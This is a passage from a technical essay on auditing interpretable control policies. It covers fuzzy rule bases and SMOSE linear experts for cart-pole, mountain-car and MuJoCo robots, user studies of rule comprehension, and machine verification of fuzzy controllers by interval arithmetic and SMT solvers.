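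In some states the rules produce a tie. Suppose the car is on the left to degree 0.2 and on the right to degree 0.8, and its velocity is low to degree 0.4 and high to degree 0.6. This system takes the smaller degree for "and", so rules 1 and 2 both fire to degree 0.2, one pushing left and the other right. They tie whenever the degree of "on the left" is no greater than either velocity degree, which covers a quarter of the states between the peaks of these four sets. The published method has no provision for ties, so the action depends on a software convention such as taking the first action on the list.

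### A grid of 315 rules

*Enhanced-FQL(λ), an Efficient and Interpretable RL with novel Fuzzy Eligibility Traces* (Jalaeian-Farimani, Xiong and Bascetta, 2026) uses a complete grid, with one cell for each combination of fuzzy sets. The cart-pole's four inputs have three, three, seven and five sets, which gives 315 cells. For each cell, the policy stores an estimate of the long-term reward for each of five force levels, or 1,575 numbers in all.

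The policy's average return late in training was −159, compared with −166 for DDPG, a standard deep reinforcement learning method. It reached the target score after 129 episodes, compared with 379 for DDPG. Jalaeian-Farimani and colleagues recommend the policy for "moderate-scale" problems, since a finer grid requires more computation. They say people can inspect the rule base directly, but they print no learned rules.

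At ten seconds a rule, reading the 315 preferred forces would take about 53 minutes. An auditor would also need to know how the policy blends them, and the published formula is odd. It makes each rule's weight proportional to

exp(w_i Q_i / β)

where w_i is the rule's normalised firing strength, Q_i is its best estimated reward and β is a positive constant. Rewards in this task are never above zero, so the Q_i are negative once the policy has learned them, and a better match then lowers a rule's weight. With Q_i = −10 and β = 1, a rule that fits the state perfectly would get about 0.00005 times the weight of a rule that doesn't fit at all. The trained controller works, so the software presumably does something different. Only the code would settle it.

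### Eight linear controllers for a robot

These fuzzy policies take at most four inputs and control one motor. Engineers have applied fuzzy control to machines with more joints (Scharf and Mandve described a fuzzy controller for a robot arm in 1985), but learned fuzzy policies for such machines seem to be rare. In *SMOSE* (2024), Vincze, Ferrarotti and colleagues write that only a few studies have tried interpretable reinforcement learning on continuous control. Only two of the studies they review have fuzzy elements. In one, Paleja and colleagues trained fuzzy decision trees that end up with sharp boundaries. In the other, Akrour, Tateo and Peters blended 40 linear controllers according to how strongly a state belonged to each of several clusters. Their policy earned a return of about 775 on the two-legged Walker2d, less than a fifth of a good neural network's return.

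SMOSE is closely related to fuzzy policies, though it is not fuzzy. It has eight linear controllers, called experts, and a router that scores each expert with a linear formula of the inputs. The expert with the highest score sets all the motors. A TSK system has exactly this form if its rules share the same widths on each input and its strongest rule takes all the weight. SMOSE therefore has the same advantage as a saturated TSK system, a single rule to trace, and the same drawback, jumps in the output where the active rule changes.

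Vincze and colleagues trained it with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard deep reinforcement learning method, on six robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They trained ten policies per robot for a million steps each. The table compares their results with those of the fuzzy policies. Higher returns are better, but each task uses a different scale, so returns are comparable only within a row. The last column gives the result of the best neural network in the same study, except where marked.

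| Task | Inputs | Motors | Readable policy | Size | Return | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 2 | 1 | Particle swarm | 2 rules, 11 numbers | −42.0 | −43.1 |
| Mountain car | 2 | 1 | Fuzzy MoCoCo | 3 rules | −96.2 | −96 (calculated policy) |
| Cart-pole, balancing | 4 | 1 | Particle swarm | 2 rules, 19 numbers | −1.3 | −1.8 |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | 4 | 1 | Particle swarm | 4 rules, 37 numbers | −32 | −151 |
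| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 | Enhanced-FQL(λ) | 315 rules | −159 | −166 |
| Swimmer | 8 | 2 | SMOSE | 216 numbers | 45 | 93 |
| Reacher, a two-joint arm | 11 | 2 | SMOSE | 288 numbers | −5.5 | −3.8 |
| Hopper, one leg | 11 | 3 | SMOSE | 384 numbers | 2,816 | 3,224 |
| Walker2d, two legs | 17 | 6 | SMOSE | 1,008 numbers | 4,224 | 4,358 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 6 | SMOSE | 1,008 numbers | 7,310 | 11,810 |
| Ant, four legs | 27 | 8 | SMOSE | 2,016 numbers | 3,245 | 5,255 |

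(The particle-swarm rows use the largest dataset, with 100,000 recorded steps. With 10,000 steps, the neural method balanced the cart-pole better than either result shown, at −0.99.)

SMOSE reached 97 per cent of the best network's return on Walker2d and 62 per cent on HalfCheetah and Ant. Three of the ten Ant runs got worse late in training, which lowered the average. Much of the Walker2d result may be due to the task, since an ordinary network with 1,842 weights did nearly as well there as one with 73,484.

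SMOSE's clear failure is Swimmer, where it earned a return of 45, compared with 93 for a neural network trained with proximal policy optimization. Readable programs evolved by other researchers earned about 280, so a task can have a good readable policy that a given algorithm fails to find. The three neural networks trained with SAC also did badly, with returns between 59 and 72, so the problem is probably the training method rather than the linear experts.

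### What 1,872 parameters contain

Vincze and colleagues report that the Walker2d policy has 1,872 parameters, of which 360 are active in any one decision. They don't itemise these totals, but one breakdown fits the figures for all six robots. A linear formula of 17 inputs has 18 parameters: 17 coefficients and a constant. In this breakdown, the router has eight such formulas, one per expert, for a total of 144 parameters. Each expert has six formulas, one per motor, for a total of 108, plus another 108 parameters that set the size of its random variations during training.

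| | One decision | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|
| Router | 144 | 144 |
| Torque formulas | 108 | 864 |
| Training noise | 108 | 864 |
| Total | 360 | 1,872 |

The finished policy drops the noise, so an auditor has to read 1,008 numbers. To trace one decision by hand, the auditor would evaluate 14 formulas with 17 multiplications each, which takes about 20 minutes at five seconds per multiplication. That is feasible for one decision but impractical for a full run of 1,000 decisions.

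A policy with fewer experts would be easier to interpret. With three, it has 378 numbers and a return of 3,921, or 93 per cent of the return with eight. With 16, it has 2,016 numbers and a return of 4,460. Vincze and colleagues chose eight to balance performance against the effort of interpretation. They did not test a policy with only one expert, which would be an ordinary linear controller with 108 numbers.

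### Reading the experts

Vincze and colleagues interpret every expert for every robot, which few studies of readable policies attempt. Reacher, a flat arm with a shoulder and an elbow, is the easiest to picture. Its fingertip has to reach a target. The inputs that matter are the target's coordinates, x_T and y_T, and the fingertip's position relative to the target, Δx and Δy.

The paper gives expert 2's elbow torque as 2.8y_T + 3.0Δx − 3.4Δy and suggests that the shoulder and elbow balance the fingertip by responding to Δx in opposite directions. But in the paper's plot of the weights, the coefficient for Δx is −3.0 at the elbow and −2.7 at the shoulder. According to the plot, then, both joints respond in the same direction, and there is no contrast to interpret. The formula for expert 1 also disagrees with the plot, giving the shoulder torque as x_T where the plot has −7.1x_T. These are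 probably copying errors, but they went unnoticed even though the policy controls only two joints.

It is also hard to tell when an expert acts. An expert needs the highest score, not merely a high one, so its own formula is not enough. Expert 7's score is −2.5y_T + 6.4Δy, from which Vincze and colleagues infer that it acts when the target is low and the fingertip is well above it. But this score is almost exactly 86.5 per cent of expert 2's plus 13.5 per cent of expert 3's:

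0.865(−3.5y_T + 8.3Δy) + 0.135(3.9y_T − 5.8Δy) ≈ −2.5y_T + 6.4Δy

By the printed scores, expert 7 never acts, because an average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers it averages, and expert 8 scores higher wherever the tiny remainder would matter. Expert 7 probably does act in practice, because training penalised uneven use of the experts. If so, the small weights left out of the printed formula determine when.

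Those omissions are larger for Walker2d. The interpretation in the appendix to *SMOSE* includes about 180 of the policy's 1,008 numbers and leaves out nearly every coefficient smaller than 2. None of the robot's seven angular velocities appears in any formula. The motors accept torques only between −1 and 1, and a joint can easily turn at 1 radian per second, so unless the inputs were rescaled first, an omitted coefficient of 1 on that joint's velocity could produce full torque by itself. The cart-pole controller uses angular velocity to brake a returning pole. An auditor who saw only the printed terms could easily miss similar braking in the robot's legs.

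The units cause another misreading. Vincze and colleagues suggest that expert 2 acts when the robot's torso height is negative, but a standing robot's torso is never below the floor. In raw units, the negative coefficient subtracts a fairly steady amount from the expert's score.

To make the router easier to read, they also trained one small decision tree per expert to predict whether that expert should act. Because the trees are separate, they can select two experts for the same state, or none.

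### Forty thousand small policies

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) studied how readability changes across many tasks. They distilled neural policies into about 40,000 smaller policies of four types: linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose conditions combine several inputs, and very small neural networks. About 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for MuJoCo robots and 400 for Atari games.

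They used two measurements in place of human readers. They estimated the effort of tracing one decision from the time a computer needs to choose an action, and the effort of reading the whole policy from the program's size in bytes. Before measuring, they rewrote each policy as a plain sequence of sums and comparisons. Without this step, efficient library code hid the computation, and policies of the same type but very different sizes got almost the same scores.

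One of their examples is a linear policy for the mountain car with nine numbers. Working through its three formulas shows that it pushes left when

velocity < 0.044 × position + 0.013

and otherwise pushes right, except that it coasts if the car is already moving right quickly. This is another version of pushing roughly in the direction of travel, with no fuzzy sets to interpret.

The small policies almost always matched their neural teachers on the simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on the robots. Some fairly simple ones solved HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs, but that required a return of only 3,000, less than half of what SMOSE earned. None solved Seaquest, an Atari game in which 180 numbers describe the objects on the screen. Kohler and colleagues tried only small policies (the largest networks had two layers of 16 neurons), so a larger readable policy might have succeeded.

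No type of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of size and performance on the lunar lander, and a tree did on the game Pong. The number of inputs best predicted how long a good policy takes to compute, with 81 per cent of the total importance in the statistical model, compared with 1 per cent for the number of actions. That result is based on 16 tasks, and it is partly built into the measurement, since a formula with more inputs takes longer to compute regardless of what it does.

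For the small networks, they also timed a program that checks whether any state in a given range can lead to a given kind of action. The checking time rose roughly exponentially as the networks became larger and slower to compute. They did not run this test on trees, which need different software. None of the four policy types was fuzzy.

Camera images have far more inputs than Seaquest's 180. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) starts with four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and uses a neural network to reduce them to 16 features. It then fits decision trees and linear models that predict the teacher's action from those features. The paper reports that these copies remain competitive and that trees generally do best.

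The 16 features for the game Ms. Pac-Man have no names, while each of Walker2d's 17 inputs has one, such as "angle of the left knee". Learned features in front of fuzzy rules have the same problem. By input count alone, Ms. Pac-Man would seem easier to audit than a walking robot. High fidelity can be uninformative here too, because one of the Ms. Pac-Man teachers took the same action in every recorded state, and a single rule with no conditions would copy those recordings perfectly.

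### Why larger machines are harder to audit

Kohler and colleagues count inputs, which measures only part of the difficulty. More inputs make a policy longer, but length is the easiest problem to deal with. A SMOSE policy's length grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs times the number of motors, while a complete grid grows exponentially. Reading 1,008 numbers is tedious but possible, and a designer can shorten the list by using fewer experts or dropping inputs that tests show make no difference.

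Reacher is also difficult to read because its joints affect each other. Suppose a two-link arm lies flat on a table, and each link is 1 metre long with a 1-kilogram weight at the far end. The arm starts at rest, and the shoulder motor applies a torque of 1 newton-metre while the elbow motor does nothing.

| Posture | Shoulder's acceleration (rad/s²) | Elbow's acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|
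| Straight | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Elbow bent at a right angle | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Folded back completely | 1.0 | 0 |

The elbow has no torque of its own. It accelerates twice as fast as the shoulder and in the opposite direction when the arm is straight, but its angle doesn't change when the arm is folded. Posture also affects which way the fingertip moves. If the arm is locked straight, an anticlockwise torque at the shoulder moves the fingertip up when the arm points right, but left when the arm points up. Vincze and colleagues often use the sign of a coefficient to infer whether the fingertip moves towards the target or away from it, but the sign alone can't establish that.

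A walking robot has six such joints, and the experts' formulas link them further. In one Walker2d expert, the right knee's torque depends almost entirely on the angle of the left knee. To find out how this affects the robot's movement, an auditor needs the robot's equations of motion, which are not in the policy. Elkan noted in 1993 that fuzzy controllers link sensors to actuators without a causal model of the machine. Most readers can supply that model for a cart-pole from everyday experience, but they need a simulator for six linked joints.

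Even a machine with two inputs and one motor can be hard to predict over time. An auditor can know every push the mountain-car rules produce and still not know whether the car gets out of the valley within the 200-step limit, because that depends on how speed builds up from one push to the next. Similarly, the cart-pole rule that pushes outward near the end of the track looks wrong because its benefit comes only after the pole has tipped.

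Nearly everything an overseer cares about in a walking robot, including whether it limps or falls, shows only over many actions. None of the Walker2d formulas describes a stride. Vincze and colleagues suggest that expert 3 handles the time between one step and the next, and that a Reacher expert which seems to move away from the target is building momentum for the others. These claims are about sequences of actions, so reading the formulas cannot confirm them. A log of which expert acted at each moment could confirm them, as could a test run with expert 3 switched off.

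## Whether people find faults by reading rules

The researchers who misread the lunar-lander rules and the Reacher arm formulas had trained those policies themselves. But a few errors in published papers can't show how often readers go wrong, or how much worse they do as a policy grows. Measuring that requires giving rules to a group of readers and scoring their answers. Researchers have run many such experiments, but mostly on the easiest of the four audit tasks, predicting the output for one input. Few of the experiments use fuzzy rules, and fewer still ask readers to find a fault.

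### Predicting a single output

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva and colleagues (2019) gave 15 people three cart-pole policies: a decision tree, a list of if-then-else rules and a simplified neural network. The participants were timed as they predicted each policy's action in five states, and then rated how interpretable the policy was. This test can show whether people can trace a small policy, but not whether they would notice if it drove the cart off the track from an untested starting point.

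In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees*, Tambwekar and colleagues (2021) asked 231 people to predict an agent's actions from a tree, a program or one of two written descriptions. People who read the tree got 1.1 to 1.3 more answers right on average than people who read a description, but participants rated one of the descriptions as significantly more useful than the tree. Those with little experience of computer science did predict better from that description, by about two answers. People may therefore prefer a description even when they predict the policy less accurately from it, so judging fuzzy rules by how natural they sound could be misleading.

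The best format seems to depend on the question. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans et al., 2011) compared formats for credit-scoring decisions and found that readers preferred tables and were more accurate with them. In 1992, however, Subramanian and colleagues found that people preferred trees to tables. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes another comparison, in which structured text beat both trees and tables when readers had to pick out the conditions that matched a case.

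Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down. Their rules recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could draw on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. The table gives the average extra time per correct answer.

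| Change to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more concept to work out | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more term in each "then" part | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| Each condition repeated once more | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from zero. A concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, like "danger" in a hierarchical fuzzy system. Participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled out its conditions each time.

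The experiment is weaker evidence against hierarchies than it looks, because it gave named concepts little chance to help. Each one appeared only twice, whereas an auditor who has learned what "effective range" means can use it in hundreds of rules. The concepts also had no familiar meaning. Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which people sometimes predicted faster when they recognised the intermediate concepts. That finding fits Magdalena's argument about hierarchies.

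None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants knew that accuracy mattered more than speed and took longer. The longest rule set had ten lines, so the results provide little evidence about a policy with hundreds of rules.

The alien rules were also crisp, so a reader could scan for the line that applied. A fuzzy policy may need fewer rules. *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers* (2025) gives an example in which three fuzzy rules draw the same boundaries as six crisp ones. But each fuzzy rule takes more work, because the reader has to calculate how strongly it applies and compare or blend it with the others to predict an output. The number of crisp rules people can handle therefore doesn't translate directly into a number of fuzzy rules.

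### Questions that involve several rules

Describing what a policy does over a region is harder than predicting one output. In the alien experiments, participants also had to decide whether changing one input would change the correctness of a recommendation. They took 9 to 21 seconds longer on this than on a prediction and made more mistakes.

In *RuleMatrix* (2018), nine people used an interactive display of 20 rules, each with one to three conditions. They answered 12 questions, mostly correctly, in just under 15 minutes, but slowed down when they had to compare several rules and inputs. One participant had trouble understanding that all the conditions in a rule must hold. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) tested 24 people on a tree-shaped display, asking, for example, which rule a given node represents. Most of them answered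 every question correctly.

The answers to such questions are on the screen, whereas a fuzzy policy's behaviour often isn't described in any single rule. For example, no rule in the particle-swarm swing-up policy describes a balanced pole. There seems to be no experiment in which people had to describe behaviour that comes from several rules acting together.

### Catching a model's mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test of whether seeing a model's workings helps people catch its mistakes. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with help from a linear formula that used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some saw the formula's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose apartments for which both formulas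 gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

People predicted the output best when they could see the two-feature formula. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, even compared with people who saw no coefficients.

The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted far too high a price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who saw the coefficients could identify the cause, yet they corrected the price less than participants who saw only the prediction. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

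The last two experiments suggest that this happened because the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. In one, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants read a note that pointed out the unusual apartments, and for them the difference between visible and hidden formulas essentially disappeared. An auditor might therefore do better by writing down what a controller should do before reading its rules.

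Those participants were lay people setting prices, and nobody had asked them to look for flaws in the formula. The experiment closest to an audit of a fuzzy system asked specialists to look for errors. *A User Study on the Utility of Context-aware Explanations*, by Fernández, Gámez and colleagues, tested 26 researchers recruited through mailing lists on fuzzy systems, about three quarters of them with doctorates. The model was a fuzzy decision tree that identified beer styles from colour, bitterness and strength. Each participant saw four classifications, two right and two wrong, along with the tree with its active branches highlighted, the degrees of membership, a description of each style and an explanation in words. They then judged whether each classification was correct, doubtful or incorrect. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

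| Classification shown | Judged correct | Judged doubtful | Judged incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, high confidence | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, low confidence | 15 | 7 | 4 |
| Wrong, high confidence | 16 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong, low confidence | 16 | 6 | 4 |

Participants accepted 32 of the 52 wrong classifications and rejected seven. They were about as likely to accept a wrong classification as a correct one that the tree made with low confidence.

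Half of the participants read explanations with an extra sentence on which features were usual or unusual for the style. Fernández and colleagues conclude that this sentence helped people find errors. The group that read it rejected five wrong classifications and the other group rejected two, so the conclusion rests on a difference of three judgements.

The poor results probably have more to do with the information participants were given than with the participants themselves. The style descriptions were based on how strongly the tree's own rules fired on validation data, without reference to the beers' true styles. Participants could tell that a classification was unusual for this tree, but they needed to know about beer to tell that it was wrong. An auditor who has a policy's rules but no independent idea of what the machine should do has the same problem.

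Nobody appears to have tested people on the last audit task, which is to confirm that a forbidden action never occurs. In the "verification" task in the alien experiments, people only checked one recommendation against the rules.

### Do interpretability scores match people's judgements?

Designers usually rely on numerical scores, most often the number of rules, instead of asking readers. *Looking for a good fuzzy system interpretability index* (Alonso, Magdalena and González-Rodríguez, 2009) compared the most common scores with people's opinions in a web poll. The answers varied enormously, although respondents fell into a few recognisable groups. The paper concluded that no single number would win wide acceptance, because people judge a system according to their own background and needs. A follow-up, *Combining users preferences and quality criteria into a new index*, proposed a score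 that can be adapted to each user's preferences.

The number of rules also did not explain the conference rankings in which a tournament of small tables ranked far above a chain with the same number of rules. In *Interpretability and Complexity of Design in the Creation of Fuzzy Logic Systems* (2019), Razak, Garibaldi and colleagues asked the same 25 people which system would be the least complex to design. In the version with three sets per input, each system received ten first-place rankings (ties were possible), although the flat system had three times as many rules as the others.

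Pontoizeau, Caillière and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Fuzzy Rule Bases*, built a tool that calculates several published interpretability criteria and tested the criteria in a user study. Some criteria captured features that made rule bases significantly more interpretable, while others mattered less than expected. This suggests that designers should keep some of the existing measures and drop others.

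Even a score that perfectly predicted people's opinions might not predict their performance. In the alien experiments, people's difficulty ratings mostly followed how long they took, but Tambwekar and colleagues found that the most popular format did not lead to the best predictions.

### Words that mean less than they seem to

Fuzzy rules could mislead readers in a way the apartment formula could not, because readers already have a meaning in mind for a word like "fast" and may not check whether the membership function matches it. A coefficient of 350,000 has no everyday meaning, so readers have to look at what it does.

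In the four-rule cart-pole controller, a still pole belongs to both the "swinging left" and "swinging right" sets to degree 0.5. When the pole is still and leaning 4° to the right, all four rules fire and the controller pushes the cart to the right with a force of 2.4 N. A literal reader would conclude that none of the rules applies, because in ordinary English a still pole isn't swinging either way.

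In another example, the beer study's printed definitions give "high" and "very high" strength the same peak, at 7.875 per cent alcohol, and the same zero, at 13.6 per cent. The strongest possible beer therefore belongs to no strength set. This is probably a typing error, since the top sets for colour and bitterness peak at the end of their ranges. But the labels "session", "standard", "high" and "very high" look sensible on their own.

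*Interpretability of fuzzy systems* acknowledges that the link between words and fuzzy sets is arbitrary in principle. It proposes cointension as a remedy, which here means that a fuzzy set should cover roughly the same things as the concept the word brings to mind. *Looking for a real-world-semantics-based approach to the interpretability of fuzzy systems* also argues for tying a system's components to what the words mean in the real world. To apply either idea, a designer has to find out what readers understand by the words, as Balázs and Kóczy did for "hot" by interviewing users.

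That is a good way to choose the original sets, but it doesn't show whether people notice when tuning has moved them. Readers could plausibly miss the change, but no published experiment seems to have tested this by shifting a rule's curve while keeping its wording fixed.

### Readers who know the machine

These experiments arguably left out the people most likely to find a fault. Lage and colleagues made their tasks about aliens so that prior knowledge couldn't help. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited lay people, and the beer study's readers were selected for their knowledge of fuzzy systems, not of brewing. In industrial fuzzy control, the reader may be an operator who has run the plant for years and whose own rules the controller copies. That operator knows what should happen before reading the rules. The same advantage improved people's corrections in the third apartment experiment.

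The wastewater rules are some evidence for this, since spotting the two bad ones took knowledge of chemistry, not of fuzzy logic.

The objection is strongest for faults that show in the wording of the rules. If a tuning algorithm has moved a curve, an expert may be more likely than a novice to miss the fault, because the wording still matches what the expert would have written. Experts can also reject a correct rule. In the cart-pole policy, the push towards the end of the track looks like a mistake until one sees that it tips the pole back. No operator has ever controlled a walking robot's six joints by hand, so there is no comparable experience to draw on.

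Tests with experts remain scarce. *How to Evaluate Fuzzy Linguistic Summaries and Fuzzy Association Rules?*, a pilot study on monitoring bipolar disorder and depression, notes that researchers still lack clear guidelines for testing explanations with people. Recent papers on readable policies often don't include such tests. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents policies as short programs that choose between ways of ordering jobs, and leaves human studies to future work. One of its conditions is a weighted sum of five quantities, which may not be easy to use even though it is easy to print. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, warn that policies extracted as trees often remain too large for people to understand reliably. Kohler and colleagues used machine measurements partly because user studies are so expensive.

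### An experiment on fault-finding

An experiment could settle much of this by planting known faults in fuzzy policies of different sizes. The sizes matter, because more inputs usually mean more rules, and a simple comparison of small and large policies would mix up the two. Four complete rule bases for the cart-pole would separate them:

| Inputs | Sets per input | Rules | Rules changed to plant a fault |
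|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 81 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 81 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 625 | 25 |

The two policies with 81 rules have different inputs but are the same length. Experience with writing such tables suggests that both inputs and length matter. According to DEX's *Combinatorial Explosion*, a guide to a method for building decision tables, tables with up to 25 entries are usually easy to fill in, those with about 100 are quite difficult, and those with more than 500 are close to impossible. The guide adds that four inputs seem harder to combine than three, even when the tables are of similar size. Nobody knows whether the same limits apply to reading a table that someone else has written.

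The faults in the last column of the table are sized to do roughly the same harm in each policy. One wrong rule in 25 affects about 4 per cent of the grid, while one in 625 affects only 0.16 per cent and would matter much less. Changing a block of neighbouring rules in the larger policies makes the comparison fair.

The planted faults should include some that show in the wording and some that don't:

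- consequents that push the wrong way
- a shifted membership function, with every rule worded as before
- missing rules
- a forbidden push that results only from blending, although every rule on its own respects the limit

Each fault should affect about the same share of states. Half of the policies should have no fault, so that a participant who rejects everything gains nothing. To get credit for finding a fault, participants would have to name a state in which the controller misbehaves. They would also predict a few outputs for each policy, which would show whether people who predict well also find faults.

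Every participant should have a simulator that can run the controller from any state, as a real auditor could. One group would have only the simulator. A second group would also have the rules in words, and could click to see the curves. A third group would have the same rules and curves, but with neutral labels such as "angle set 3". Comparing the first two groups would show whether reading rules adds anything to testing. If the second group found more wrong consequents but fewer shifted curves than the third, the descriptive labels would be helping readers notice faults visible in the rules but making them miss faults in the curves.

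Half of the participants should be control engineers who have worked with similar machines. Half of each group should write down what the controller ought to do before seeing it, since a similar step seemed to help in the apartment experiments.

If people find 70 per cent of the faults in the smallest policy and 50 per cent in the largest, an 80 per cent chance of detecting that drop requires about 93 independent judgements for each size. With four sizes and three groups, the full experiment would need about 1,116 judgements of faulty policies. Comparing fault types, or engineers with novices, would require more.

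A smaller version could keep the policies with 25 and 625 rules, the faults with wrong consequents and shifted curves, and two groups of engineers, one with the simulator alone and one with worded rules. Each engineer would audit four faulty policies and four sound ones, which would take a little under three hours at 20 minutes a policy. Collecting 93 judgements for each combination would require 186 engineers.

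## Checking a rule base by machine

A computer program can check far more rules than a person can read, and some programs can prove a claim about every possible state, which no number of test runs can do. The question must be exact, such as "can this controller push left while the pole leans at least 5° to the right?" rather than "is this controller safe?" Some questions can be answered from the rules alone, others also require the membership functions, and the hardest also require a model of the machine being controlled.

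### Gaps, contradictions and duplicates

The simplest programs compare rules in pairs. *Fuzzy Rule-Based Models*, a set of lecture slides, sorts the pairs like this:

| | Similar consequents | Different consequents |
|---|---|---|
| Similar antecedents | Redundant | In conflict |
| Different antecedents | Could perhaps be merged | No problem |

A policy with 625 rules has 195,000 pairs, which a computer can compare in moments.

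One score in the slides measures how badly two rules conflict. For each recorded state, it compares the degree to which both antecedents hold with the degree to which both consequents hold. Suppose the rules are "if the pole is leaning right, push right" and "if the cart is near the right end of the track, push left". If the antecedents hold to degrees 0.8 and 0.6, they hold together to degree 0.6. No force pushes both left and right, so the consequents hold together to degree 0. A standard formula, min(1, 1 − 0.6 + 0), gives the pair a score of 0.4 for that state, where 1 means no conflict. If the data contain no state where both antecedents hold, the pair looks consistent.

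Neighbouring rules in any fuzzy controller need different consequents for the output to change, so a conflict isn't always a fault. A person has to judge which of the conflicts the program lists are faults.

A program can easily find gaps in a grid by listing the cells that have no rule. For the three-rule mountain-car policy of Bishop and colleagues, it would list 11 of the 16 cells. With clustered or short rules, it has to search for a state in which every rule's firing strength is below some minimum, and this search becomes harder as inputs are added.

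These checks would miss a shifted curve, because the rules stay as complete and consistent as before.

### Limits on the action

To find such faults, a program has to calculate what the controller does. The four-rule cart-pole controller could push left while the pole leaned right. Suppose a designer adds the sets "upright" and "still", which gives nine rules with these forces in newtons:

| | Swinging left | Still | Swinging right |
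|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning left | −10 | −6 | −5 |
| Upright | −4 | 0 | +4 |
| Leaning right | +5 | +6 | +10 |

The fuzzy sets are triangles, with peaks at −10°, 0° and +10° for the pole's angle and at −50°, 0° and +50° per second for its angular velocity. Each triangle falls to zero at its neighbours' peaks. Can this controller push left when the pole leans at least 5° to the right?

The risk is greatest when the pole is swinging back to the left. Let a be the degree of "leaning right" and s the degree of "swinging left", so that "upright" holds to degree 1 − a and "still" to degree 1 − s. Four rules fire, and their weighted average is

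y = 6a(1−s) − 4(1−a)s + 5as = 6a − 4s + 3as

For leans of 5° or more, a lies between 0.5 and 1, and s can be anything from 0 to 1.

Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately and adds the bounds. The three terms range from 3 to 6, from −4 to 0, and from 0 to 3, so the force lies between −1 and 9 N. Because the lower bound is negative, it doesn't rule out a push to the left. But it uses s = 1 in one term and s = 0 in another, and s can't have both values at once. Dividing the range of s into four equal slices reduces this error. In the worst slice, where s is between 0.75 and 1, the lower bound is 3 − 4 + 1.125 = 0.125 N. All four slices have positive lower bounds, which proves that the controller never pushes left in these states.

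Triangular sets also allow an exact answer. If either a or s is fixed, the force changes linearly with the other, so the largest and smallest forces must occur at the corners of the region. The forces at the corners are 3, 6, 0.5 and 5 N. When the pole swings right instead, they are 3, 6, 7 and 10 N. The controller therefore always pushes right when the pole leans at least 5° to the right. The same formula shows that it can push left at leans of up to 4.4°.

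This check would catch a shifted curve. If the angle curves were 3° further right, a 5° lean would give a = 0.2, and the force could be as low as −2.2 N.

The corner method needs constant consequents as well as triangular sets. Suppose the rules are "if x is low, output 0" and "if x is high, output 1 − x", where "high" holds to degree x. The output is x(1 − x), which is 0 at both ends but 0.25 in the middle, so checking only the corners would miss the peak. Gaussian sets involve exponentials that some solvers can't handle exactly. More inputs mean more corners. A four-input cart-pole grid with five sets per input has 256 cells with 16 corners each, while a Walker2d grid with only three sets per input has 131,072 cells with 131,072 corners each.

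For harder formulas, engineers use a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, such as Microsoft's Z3, to search for a state that breaks the limit. The solver either finds one or proves that none exists, though it may run out of time on difficult problems.

### Published checks of fuzzy controllers

Few people have published such proofs for fuzzy controllers. Timothy Arnett worked on all four projects described here, so most of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers. In *A Fuzzy Logic Approach for Separation Assurance and Collision Avoidance* (2017), Cook, Arnett and Cohen checked how small drones turn to avoid each other. In *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, Arnett, Cook and colleagues checked a controller that holds a pendulum upright. In *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (2023), Ernest,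 Arnett and Phillips checked a genetic fuzzy tree that commands a squad in the video game StarCraft 2. *Improving the safety of unmanned aerial systems* (2022), a promotional article that Research Outreach produced with the researchers, describes a tree that steers a drone along a virtual corridor.

| Controller | Size | Property | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | Two systems of 3 rules | Always turns in the intended direction | Proved |
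| Pendulum | 49 rules | Pushes back whenever the pendulum is moving away from upright | Proved |
| StarCraft 2 squad | 150 rules | Four limits on healing and firing | One held after training; designers fixed the other three, then proved them |
| Drone in a corridor | Tree with five distance sensors | Four limits, such as turning away from a wall less than 50 m away | Several violated |

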